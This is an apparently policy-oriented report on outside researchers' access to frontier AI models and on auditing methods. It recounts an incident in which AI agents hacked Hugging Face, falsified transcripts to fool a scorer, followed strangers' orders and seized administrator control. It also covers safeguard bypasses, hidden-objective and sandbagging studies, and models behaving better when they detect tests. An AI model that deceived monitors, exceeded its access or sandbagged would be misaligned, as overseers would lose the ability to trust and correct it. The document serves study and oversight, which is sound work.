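OpenAI first said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. The agreed questions were broad enough for the investigators to find a different, more surprising explanation in the agents' reasoning. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that cheated. The attack seems to have been mainly a search for information about that scorer. OpenAI was not running such a check, so any of these agents could have submitted its calculated flag and passed.

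The agents' reasoning also helps in judging how worrying the falsified records are. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress who had written to OpenAI about the incident, described agents altering transcripts "to avoid detection" in his second letter, on 2 September (Casar, 2026). In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not people. That is still deception, and a monitor that relied on those transcripts would still have a false record. But nobody outside OpenAI could have made the distinction without the raw chain of thought. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* pointed out that OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim model reasoning.

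The questions were much less useful for identifying causes. METR had earlier described what an investigation of this kind should cover, and six of the seven questions resemble ones on its list. The agreement left out three of METR's topics: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI added the question about ExploitGym. As a result, the only question directly about a cause concerned the test. Wijk and colleagues could report that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, but they could not judge how much this mattered compared with the way OpenAI had trained the model.

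An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board. Following this up was outside the investigators' scope. OpenAI later wrote in its technical report that it had trained the main model for persistence and for working with other agents, and that some of this training took place while the earlier, unintended message board was available. The model could plausibly have picked up the habit then. The investigators did not see the report before OpenAI published it, and checking its claims was also outside their scope.

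The end date made even the evidence that was in scope harder to verify. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of the system that stored it, so they could have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely because they had seen agents try to delete messages and never succeed, but they had no transcripts from after 13 July to check this against.

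Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, do most of the reading. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had plainly acted deceptively. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose, though they noticed no instance of this.

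Fixing the questions in advance let the parties reach an agreement eight days after OpenAI's first disclosure and start work that same evening. It also gave OpenAI some assurance that the three outside investigators would not explore its confidential training information. The investigators could examine what had happened without having to say what they expected to find. However, they could not add questions. OpenAI supplied more data on each visit, but the list of questions and the dates stayed the same, even when the data gave reason to look beyond them.

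### Redaction and the argument over independence

OpenAI redacted the investigators' report mainly to protect its intellectual property. The private version given to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked where they had done so. OpenAI also removed details about how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. However, those conclusions answer OpenAI's seven questions, so material about training could be unimportant to them and still matter a great deal to anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

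OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made edits in response. They acknowledge that concern about future access also influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They stand by their conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

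On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and withhold future invitations. Another thought the researchers should have withdrawn publicly once it was clear that the behaviour had begun before the period their records covered. Others replied that OpenAI had let the researchers return twice when the first data was insufficient. Withdrawing would probably have been a mistake. It would have put pressure on OpenAI, but if OpenAI had not given way, the public would have had only the company's account, which quoted hardly anything from the models.

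Casar's objection is harder to answer. In August he had asked OpenAI to release its logs and answer a list of questions. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to its own publications and the outside investigation. Casar responded that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. His unanswered questions included how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access, and whether the company had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as some reports alleged. The investigators had no mandate to look into either. When a company answers broad questions by citing a narrow investigation, people who have not read the investigation's terms may think the matter is settled.

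### What each approach could see

For its periodic review, METR had working models to test, which the July investigators lacked, and it could compare findings across four companies. The July investigators had a detailed record of real misbehaviour on a scale that an assessor would struggle to stage, and they could name the company responsible. Both groups depended on the developers' goodwill. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said of companies that give evaluators voluntary access, "You have to stay on their good side".

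Neither was in place when the warnings appeared. METR's assessment window closed on 16 March, the first notes in Artifactory date from May, and METR had only tentative plans to repeat the exercise late in the year. A review in June might have caught the problem, since METR asks how companies monitor their agents and the alert of 27 June is the kind of record relevant to that question. But METR relied on what the companies chose to supply, and OpenAI might not have thought to include the main model, a research prototype that only a few of its staff used. Assessors who stay for months, which the companies pledged in September to allow, would have a better chance of catching such a problem.

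An investigation that starts only after an incident also depends on someone outside the company noticing it. Nothing about OpenAI's own alert on 19 July suggested a link to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the link with help from a company that had detected the attack, disclosed it and kept its own records. California's incident-reporting law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, according to Goyal and colleagues. No victim came forward over the agents' activity in May and June, and no outsider investigated it.

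## What restrictions do outside researchers meet, and how are they justified?

OpenAI had a specific reason not to let the July investigators run its main model, which had just attacked another company. Most outside researchers never investigate such an incident and instead face standing rules about which models they can use, how much, for what purpose and from which country. Each rule usually has a sensible reason, but a reason that justifies one restriction may not justify another.

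### Models that only selected partners can use

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to "a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers" through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for helping operators of critical software find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic had added 150 organisations to the programme the week before, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

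Anthropic restricted Mythos because it is good at hacking. In one of the company's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write attack code for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. If companies that make widely used software get such a model first, they can fix their code before criminals have anything similar. Anthropic therefore chose its partners by how much damage an attack on them would do. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

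A safety research group cannot meet that criterion, however good its security is, so a year of security audits would not have brought it any closer to getting Mythos. One safety researcher wrote in an online discussion in mid-2026 that he had expected security to be the main obstacle to getting the best models, and that he had learned from Glasswing that he was wrong.

The restriction prevents researchers who study models from examining the most capable one with its safeguards lifted. It also means that researchers who use models as assistants, to write code for experiments or check an argument, have to work with a more restricted model than Anthropic's own staff can use. Some safety researchers expect this gap in access to matter more as AI does more of the research, because a group whose model is six months behind might then work at a fraction of the speed.

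Anthropic's criterion makes sense for repairing software, but it is not evidence that safety groups would be dangerous users. The company promised broader access to Mythos 5 "soon", although Axios reported that it had no clear timeline. When Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, Anthropic again restricted it to organisations in Glasswing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

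Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how this approach lets AI companies influence which defenders get the best tools. The companies have a similar influence over research. Harrington and Vermeulen's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reviewed six developers and warned that a company running its own access programme can favour research that suits its priorities or poses less of a threat to its business.

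Outsiders have even less chance of examining a model that a company never releases, and may not know it exists. A developer can argue that such a model poses no risk to the public, but the main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype.

### Short tests on shared connections

Assessors who do get a model before release may not be able to use it much. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now had days with a model instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to it with other testers, and the developer capped how many requests that connection could handle.

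A daily limit on attempts mostly blocks the search for rare failures. An assessor needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. If the connection allows 2,000 attempts a day and four groups share it equally, each group gets 500 a day and needs 60 days to reach 30,000. In one week, a group makes 3,500 attempts and has about a 30 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

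New tests can be expensive as well as slow to build. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that someone had asked it for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find serious unpublished flaws. To do this responsibly, it would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

The likely reasons for these limits are competition and a shortage of computing power. A developer that waits another month may lose customers to a rival, and every request from a tester uses chips that could serve those customers. These are real business concerns, but they are not safety reasons. Caps do have one security benefit, because copying a model through its answers takes a great many answers. A developer that knows the assessor can raise the cap for that one account and manage the risk by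 monitoring its use. The former METR researcher Lawrence Chan attributes both the short windows and the limited connections to access being voluntary.

### Safeguards that refuse safety research

Every request to Fable goes through classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous content. If one flags a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists three areas where this happens: hacking techniques, much of biology, and "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks". These tasks include building the systems that train a large language model (LLM) across many chips.

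At first, Anthropic had Fable give weakened answers to requests about AI development without telling users. It disclosed this in the system card, a 319-page safety document published with the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Around the same time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic had written that the world should have the option of slowing frontier AI development, but that Anthropic would not pause alone and let the "least cautious" catch up.

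A hidden limit is worse for an assessor than an open refusal. Suppose an assessor gives Fable 100 tasks to measure how much it could speed up AI research, and it fails 60 of them. If the safeguards are visible, the assessor can exclude the blocked tasks and report on the rest. But an assessor who doesn't know that safeguards weakened some answers will underestimate the model's ability, and would struggle to notice the error with only black-box access. Critics learned of this limit because Anthropic disclosed it. The company deserves credit for that, though the disclosure was one paragraph in a very long document.

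The policy drew fierce criticism. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Anthropic apologised the day after the release and made the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought the company should have dropped the whole category.

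Visible limits still stop some legitimate work, because AI safety is hard to separate from AI development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the boundary is very blurry, if it exists at all, and that a classifier would enforce even a clear boundary imperfectly. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a change in training makes a model more honest has to train models, and the code may look much like a competitor's.

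Researchers' accounts of Fable differ. In the same online discussion, one reported that it refused to help with an unusual design for a small experimental model. He stopped using it for that work, partly because he feared it would secretly weaken the answers it did give. Another had put about two million tokens of research on small models through Fable without being blocked, though he took care to word his requests neutrally. A third reported that the cybersecurity filters were a serious obstacle to his group's research on keeping AI systems under control. This is plausible because such research often involves asking a model to attack a monitor or escape from a sandbox. These are individual reports from the first weeks after release, and Anthropic has since changed its classifiers, but they suggest that the cybersecurity filters may obstruct more safety research than the filters for AI development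 do.

Some features of the system are particularly awkward for safety researchers. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a folder of transcripts from earlier attacks could trigger a block. Fable refuses any attempt to extract its reasoning, and no other model answers instead. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable answers, including those about AI development. Developers can also suspend accounts. In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen found that researchers testing a model for weaknesses risked losing access for breaking the developer's terms of service, and that few companies offered an adequate way to appeal.

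Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its hacking classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless. With this "safety margin", someone who gets slightly past the filter still has not reached anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends the biology filter on similar grounds, saying that if the company had not started with a very broad filter, it would have had to delay the model for everybody. The filters were broad enough that a journalist's question "What is protein?" set one off, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

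This is a reasonable justification for restricting anonymous members of the public, but a weaker one for blocking someone whose identity and work the developer has checked.

### Programmes for vetted users

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept this point for cybersecurity. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The AI-written news site Machine Herald (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get the model's general abilities while classifiers monitor for suspicious activity. Users who pass an identity check get further features for professional defensive work. Security researchers whom OpenAI has vetted and invited get more permissive versions of the model. Companies can also request access for a whole security team. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, people who need the most permissive models can only express interest and wait for an invitation,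 and those with trusted access must still follow OpenAI's usage policies.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for people whose legitimate defensive work the safeguards impede. It applies to Claude Opus, the less capable family of models that takes over when Fable blocks a request. A security researcher who passes can therefore get fewer refusals from Opus, but the programme does not cover Fable or Mythos.

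Both programmes require applicants to establish who they are and what they want to do, but not to show that something is wrong with the model. Applicants can meet these requirements without having seen the model's inner workings or its less restricted version, which avoids the main form of the circularity problem. The problem may still arise at OpenAI's top level, where researchers with a record of similar work are presumably more likely to be invited.

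OpenAI has stricter requirements for biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, so a capable researcher without an institution cannot apply. OpenAI also examines the institutions' governance, biosafety and security.

There appears to be no equivalent for research on AI development. Anthropic's current help page, which covers the newer Fable 5.2, mentions plans to open up access for cyberdefence and biology, but none for people blocked for AI development. In the mid-2026 discussion, a participant who knew the cybersecurity programmes could not recall one for AI research.

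Some assessors negotiate exceptions. METR reported that, for testing before release, OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, and the EU's code of practice tells developers to provide such versions to evaluators where appropriate. But one discussion participant wrote that Apollo Research had no version of Fable without the strict filters on AI development. A METR researcher added that always having to work under those filters would seriously damage METR's ability to measure how good models are at AI research.

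OpenAI has other schemes for outside safety researchers, but they do not fill this gap. In late 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply for early access to its next models, but did not offer lasting permission to use a less restricted version. Its Safety Fellowship pays outsiders to do independent safety research from September 2026 to February 2027 (The Next Web, *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*). Fellows receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing credits, but no access to the company's internal systems (Particle News, *OpenAI launches paid safety fellowship for independent AI risk research*).

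A programme for AI development would be harder to run than one for cybersecurity. A security tester can show a client's written permission to attack a particular system, but a safety researcher has no comparable document, and a competitor could truthfully describe much of its own work as safety research. The developer would also have a conflict of interest in judging whether an applicant's research competes with its own. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that policymakers create an independent intermediary to run researcher access, partly because they did not trust companies to choose fairly.

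### Nationality and export rules

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government placed export controls on both. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

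The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, and other people could use several of them to check it.

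For nearly three weeks the order prevented almost everyone outside Anthropic and the government from studying either model, including anyone who wanted to check the Amazon finding. By the time access returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Reporting a weakness may therefore make the model harder for other researchers to use.

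Governments have some reason to care where a user is, because a court can more easily punish someone within its jurisdiction for leaking a dangerous tool. But this order treated a foreign scientist at an American university the same as a foreigner abroad, and it would have let an American living overseas use the models.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to US organisations on 1 September but not to the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had tested all of Anthropic's earlier releases of this kind, according to Kelly. The first reports described this as Anthropic's choice, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported British fears that only Washington would get to review frontier models. About two weeks later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI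 and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until the US government had tested them, and that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Until then, the public could not tell who was behind the refusal.

An administration official told Politico, Stan's source, that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. That could justify a short delay, but it is a less convincing reason to keep a close ally's testers waiting while private American companies were already using the model. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to both the British and American institutes. In October the administration reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But the British institute's access is still voluntary, and the episode showed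 that it can depend on a government as well as a developer.

### Theft, copying, misuse and privacy

Most of these rules stem from a few fears about what outsiders might take or reveal. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, brought together 39 experts to examine them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out seven kinds of security risk in the resulting report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops. The report nevertheless argues against blanket restrictions and for matching protections to the access each test needs.

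Theft of weights is the most serious fear, because a developer cannot take back a copied model. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against sending people copies, but it has little bearing on a researcher who types questions into a less restricted model running on the developer's computers.

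Trade secrets are harder to protect with technology, since an assessor who learns how a company trains its models could take that knowledge to another job. Developers can use contracts to limit what the assessor does with it. The risk is real, but developers already face it from their own staff. In the main case that Hurel and colleagues cite, US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing details of the company's supercomputing systems for training AI.

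A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, a method called distillation. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this through OpenAI's ordinary commercial service. Token probabilities and raw chains of thought are better training material than plain answers, so developers have reason to guard them more closely. But an assessor usually needs them only for a limited set of tests, and the developer can record every request.

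The risk of misuse is the best reason for keeping safeguards on. A version of Mythos that helps a researcher measure hacking ability would also help a criminal who stole the researcher's password. In August 2025 attackers stole login tokens from Salesloft's Drift, an outside chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large amounts of customer data. The tokens were valuable because those companies had trusted Drift with access. A developer can reduce this danger with hardware login keys, access that expires on a set date and alerts for unusual use, but a skilled enough attacker may get past all three.

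Users' privacy matters for research that relies on real conversations. These would be the best source for someone studying how often a chatbot encourages a delusion, for example, but many contain medical or family details that the user never meant to share. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers shared no information about usage trends. Privacy cannot explain that, since a company can publish how often something happens without publishing anyone's messages. Harrington and Vermeulen suggested that researchers could also collect conversations from volunteers. Volunteers may not be typical users, so company data would still be better for estimating how common a problem is.

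Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they list are hypothetical and that their real examples do not necessarily involve outside assessments. LLaMA is their closest example of harm from sharing a model with researchers. Very few outsiders have had deep access to a frontier model, so this record gives companies little assurance that such access is safe and cannot show that assessors are dangerous.

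### Would a few more trusted people make much difference?

Some safety researchers argue that a small, vetted group of outsiders would add little to the risk that a developer already accepts from its own staff. The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Suppose N employees can use a sensitive model, and each has a small probability q of leaking or misusing it in a given year. The yearly risk is then roughly N × q. Adding n outsiders, each with probability r, makes it

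N × q + n × r

In an invented example, 1,000 employees each pose a yearly risk of one in 100,000, which adds up to about 1 per cent. Adding 200 outsiders who are just as trustworthy raises the total to 1.2 per cent. If each outsider is five times as risky as an employee, adding them doubles the original risk to 2 per cent.

The argument therefore depends on outsiders being about as safe as staff, which there are reasons to doubt. Employees work on company-managed computers, under company rules and monitoring, and they can lose their jobs. An outside group uses its own laptops and passwords, which may have weaknesses of their own. The number of people with access can also be a misleading measure of risk, because one badly protected organisation may let an attacker in even if few of its staff have access. A hostile government that cannot place a spy inside Anthropic might find it easier to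 set up a plausible research group and apply for access.

The comparison also assumes that the developer is right to give so many employees access. If it isn't, it might be better to restrict staff as well. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and others have argued that companies will want systems that stay secure even when someone with an employee's access turns against the company, and that such systems would make it easier to let outsiders in.

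In one respect, Project Glasswing strengthens the argument for giving safety groups access. By June 2026 Anthropic had given about 200 outside organisations access to Mythos, and adding ten safety groups would have increased that number by 5 per cent. Anthropic could answer that its partners justify the extra risk by repairing software that millions of people use. Safety groups would have to show a comparable benefit.

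## How much more do assessors find with deeper access?

A safety group that asks for deeper access has to argue that it would find problems it could not find from outside. Researchers have begun to test that claim by comparing what assessors find at different levels of access. The results depend on the question. A model's outputs are enough to answer some questions, but on others an assessor who sees only outputs does no better than guessing.

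### The case against relying on outputs

Casper and colleagues made the original case in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An assessor who gets a harmful answer has proved that the model can give one, but no finite number of prompts can rule out a failure without further assumptions. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

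Internal access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An assessor who only reads its answers can collect examples of pandering, or fail to find any. With access to the model's activations, the assessor can also train a simple program to predict from them whether the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the program fails, the model is probably not tracking the user's politics and so has no basis for pandering to them. A better program might succeed, so this is not proof, but it is stronger evidence than a list of fair-looking answers.

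Google took the opposite view when it lobbied the European Union in 2021. It claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated, but their paper surveys techniques and does not measure how much more an assessor finds with each kind of access. It also describes a way around the restrictions. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then trying them on the closed ones.

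### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues set out to measure the value of access, data (the number of questions an assessor can ask) and computing power. If more questions can make up for missing access, a developer could keep its secrets and still allow a good audit.

In their experiments, a small neural network called a probe takes the assessor's place. It receives the information an assessor would have and returns a verdict. The method has four steps:

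1. Choose a question about a model, such as whether a reply is a lie, to which the researchers already know the answer.
2. Fix a level of access, an amount of data and a size of probe, then train the probe within those limits.
3. Score the probe on cases it has not seen.
4. Repeat this for every combination, and look for combinations with equal scores.

Let P(a, n, c) be the best score that any of the probes reaches with access a, n questions and computing power c. An assessor can replace access with data if, for some number of questions,

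P(low access, many questions, c) = P(high access, few questions, c)

If the left side stays lower no matter how many questions the assessor asks, only deeper access can close the gap. P is a lower bound on what an assessor could achieve, because someone might design a better probe.

At the lowest level of access, the probe gets only the model's final answer. The next level adds the model's raw score or token probabilities. Further levels add activations from the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. Even at the deepest level, the probe cannot change activations, fine-tune the model or access the training data, so the study compares black-box with grey-box access and does not test full white-box access.

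### Where outputs are enough, and where they are useless

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

If a model approves 60 per cent of applicants in one group and 50 per cent in the other, the gap is 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and measured the probe's mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimate and the true gap. An error of 0.02 means the estimates were off by two percentage points on average.

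Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Asking more questions reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because a fairness gap is measured from a model's outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. A developer could reasonably refuse to show a fairness auditor the model's activations if it lifted the daily cap on questions.

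The researchers then tested whether a probe could catch a developer that cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. A bank might hide a discriminatory refusal this way, by reporting the decision for a similar applicant whom the model approved. In the experiment, the substitute was the most similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

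The metric for this task was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen manipulated answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

With only the model's yes-or-no answers, detection stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of questions or the size of the probe. A swapped "yes" looks exactly like an honest one, so the probe could have detected the swap only by learning the whole model. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06 and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing detection to roughly 0.69. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains information about the input the model actually processed.

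An average of 0.69 is far from reliable, even though the cheating developer in this experiment made detection easier by handing over the genuine activations for the substitute input. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking activations across many layers would be harder than flipping one answer, but they did not test this. The models were also tiny, with five numbers as input. The result at the lowest level of access is more general, because it follows from the answers containing no trace of the swap.

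### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

The remaining task used four language models, Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, ranging from 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to say whether a statement was true, with instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction.

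| Typical AUROC for detecting lies | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given 100 transcripts and one of the model's hidden layers did slightly better than a probe given 30 times as many transcripts and no hidden layers. The best results needed both more transcripts and internal access. Nearly all the benefit of internal access came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

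The value of access also depended on the model. With only the text of the replies, detection was at 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. An access rule that works well for one company's model may therefore work badly for another's.

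Even with an AUROC of 0.98, an assessor could not trust each result from a lie detector. A detector of about that quality might catch 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest replies. If one reply in 100 is a lie, then among 10,000 replies it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies. The assessor would have to check all 585 some other way.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. These included models denying that they knew something when a user stated a harmful purpose, and models claiming the opposite of how they usually describe themselves. With the most data and the deepest access, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kinds of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. For lies in which a model changed its answer under pressure from a harmful request, Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, which is about chance.

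More access sometimes made this worse. Detection of that last kind of lie was best with token probabilities and declined as the probe received hidden layers. More transcripts also tended to make detection worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra information let the probes specialise in the lies they had trained on. The probes may partly have learned to recognise an instruction to lie, which would be useless when a model lies without one. A real assessor is mostly interested in uninstructed lies and has no list of correct answers to train on.

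### Finding a hidden objective

Those probes were built to detect a known target. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), tested a harder problem through a game. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers in training, even where that system rewarded the wrong things. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams had to find the objective without being told what it was.

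Three teams found the model's hidden objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and studied the activations with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into features a person may be able to interpret. The researchers also found that they could get information by having the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to hide its objective only when writing as the assistant. Goyal and colleagues point out that teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to an ordinary interface did not.

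This result is suggestive, but it comes from only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The effects of having the weights and having the training data also can't be separated, because the successful teams had both. Anthropic researchers later gave the same challenge to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and the agent won 42 per cent of the time, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

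Human teams cannot repeat such a game, because they already know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested it on 56 versions of Llama, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses at the behaviour.

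Audits succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text without taking the role of an assistant. White-box tools helped on the easiest models to audit, raising success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but made results slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confessing. For the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

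One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one of the models that had it, the investigator found it once in 16 attempts by chatting, eight times with a sparse autoencoder and 15 times with the text-continuation tool. No white-box tool helped the investigator find another behaviour, which was giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. But when the target wrote the user's messages, it kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then identified the favouritism in almost every attempt.

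The investigator often had useful evidence but failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder identified features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest. The target then produced confessions to faults it did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

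These results weaken any claim that inspecting a model's internals is automatically better than questioning it. They do less to weaken the broader case for access, because the investigator was a small model by frontier standards and had no tools to fine-tune the target or search its training data, as the successful human teams could. The best black-box tools also needed control over the format of the conversation, which an ordinary chat window does not offer, so an outsider might still need the developer's permission to use them.

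In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately hid an ability during tests. Another team had to identify those two. In a combined 160 hours of work with prompts and activations, the assessors classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. Probes of the activations were more informative than black-box methods but raised false alarms. After a further 80 hours in which they could train the models, the assessors classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than guessing.

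Training was much more useful for revealing what the models could do. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored every sandbagging model's full performance. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so the assessors could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. But someone testing whether a model could help build a weapon mainly needs to know what it can do, not whether it was hiding the ability. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be harder to restore in models that sandbag without being trained to than in models that researchers have trained to sandbag.

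### Models that recognise a test

Black-box tests become less reliable if models behave better when they detect signs of testing. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper written with the auditing nonprofit AVERI, gives this as its main reason for internal access. Asking more questions may not solve the problem, because the model may detect signs of testing in those too.

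Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to see whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. When they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. An assessor with only a standard interface cannot make these edits.

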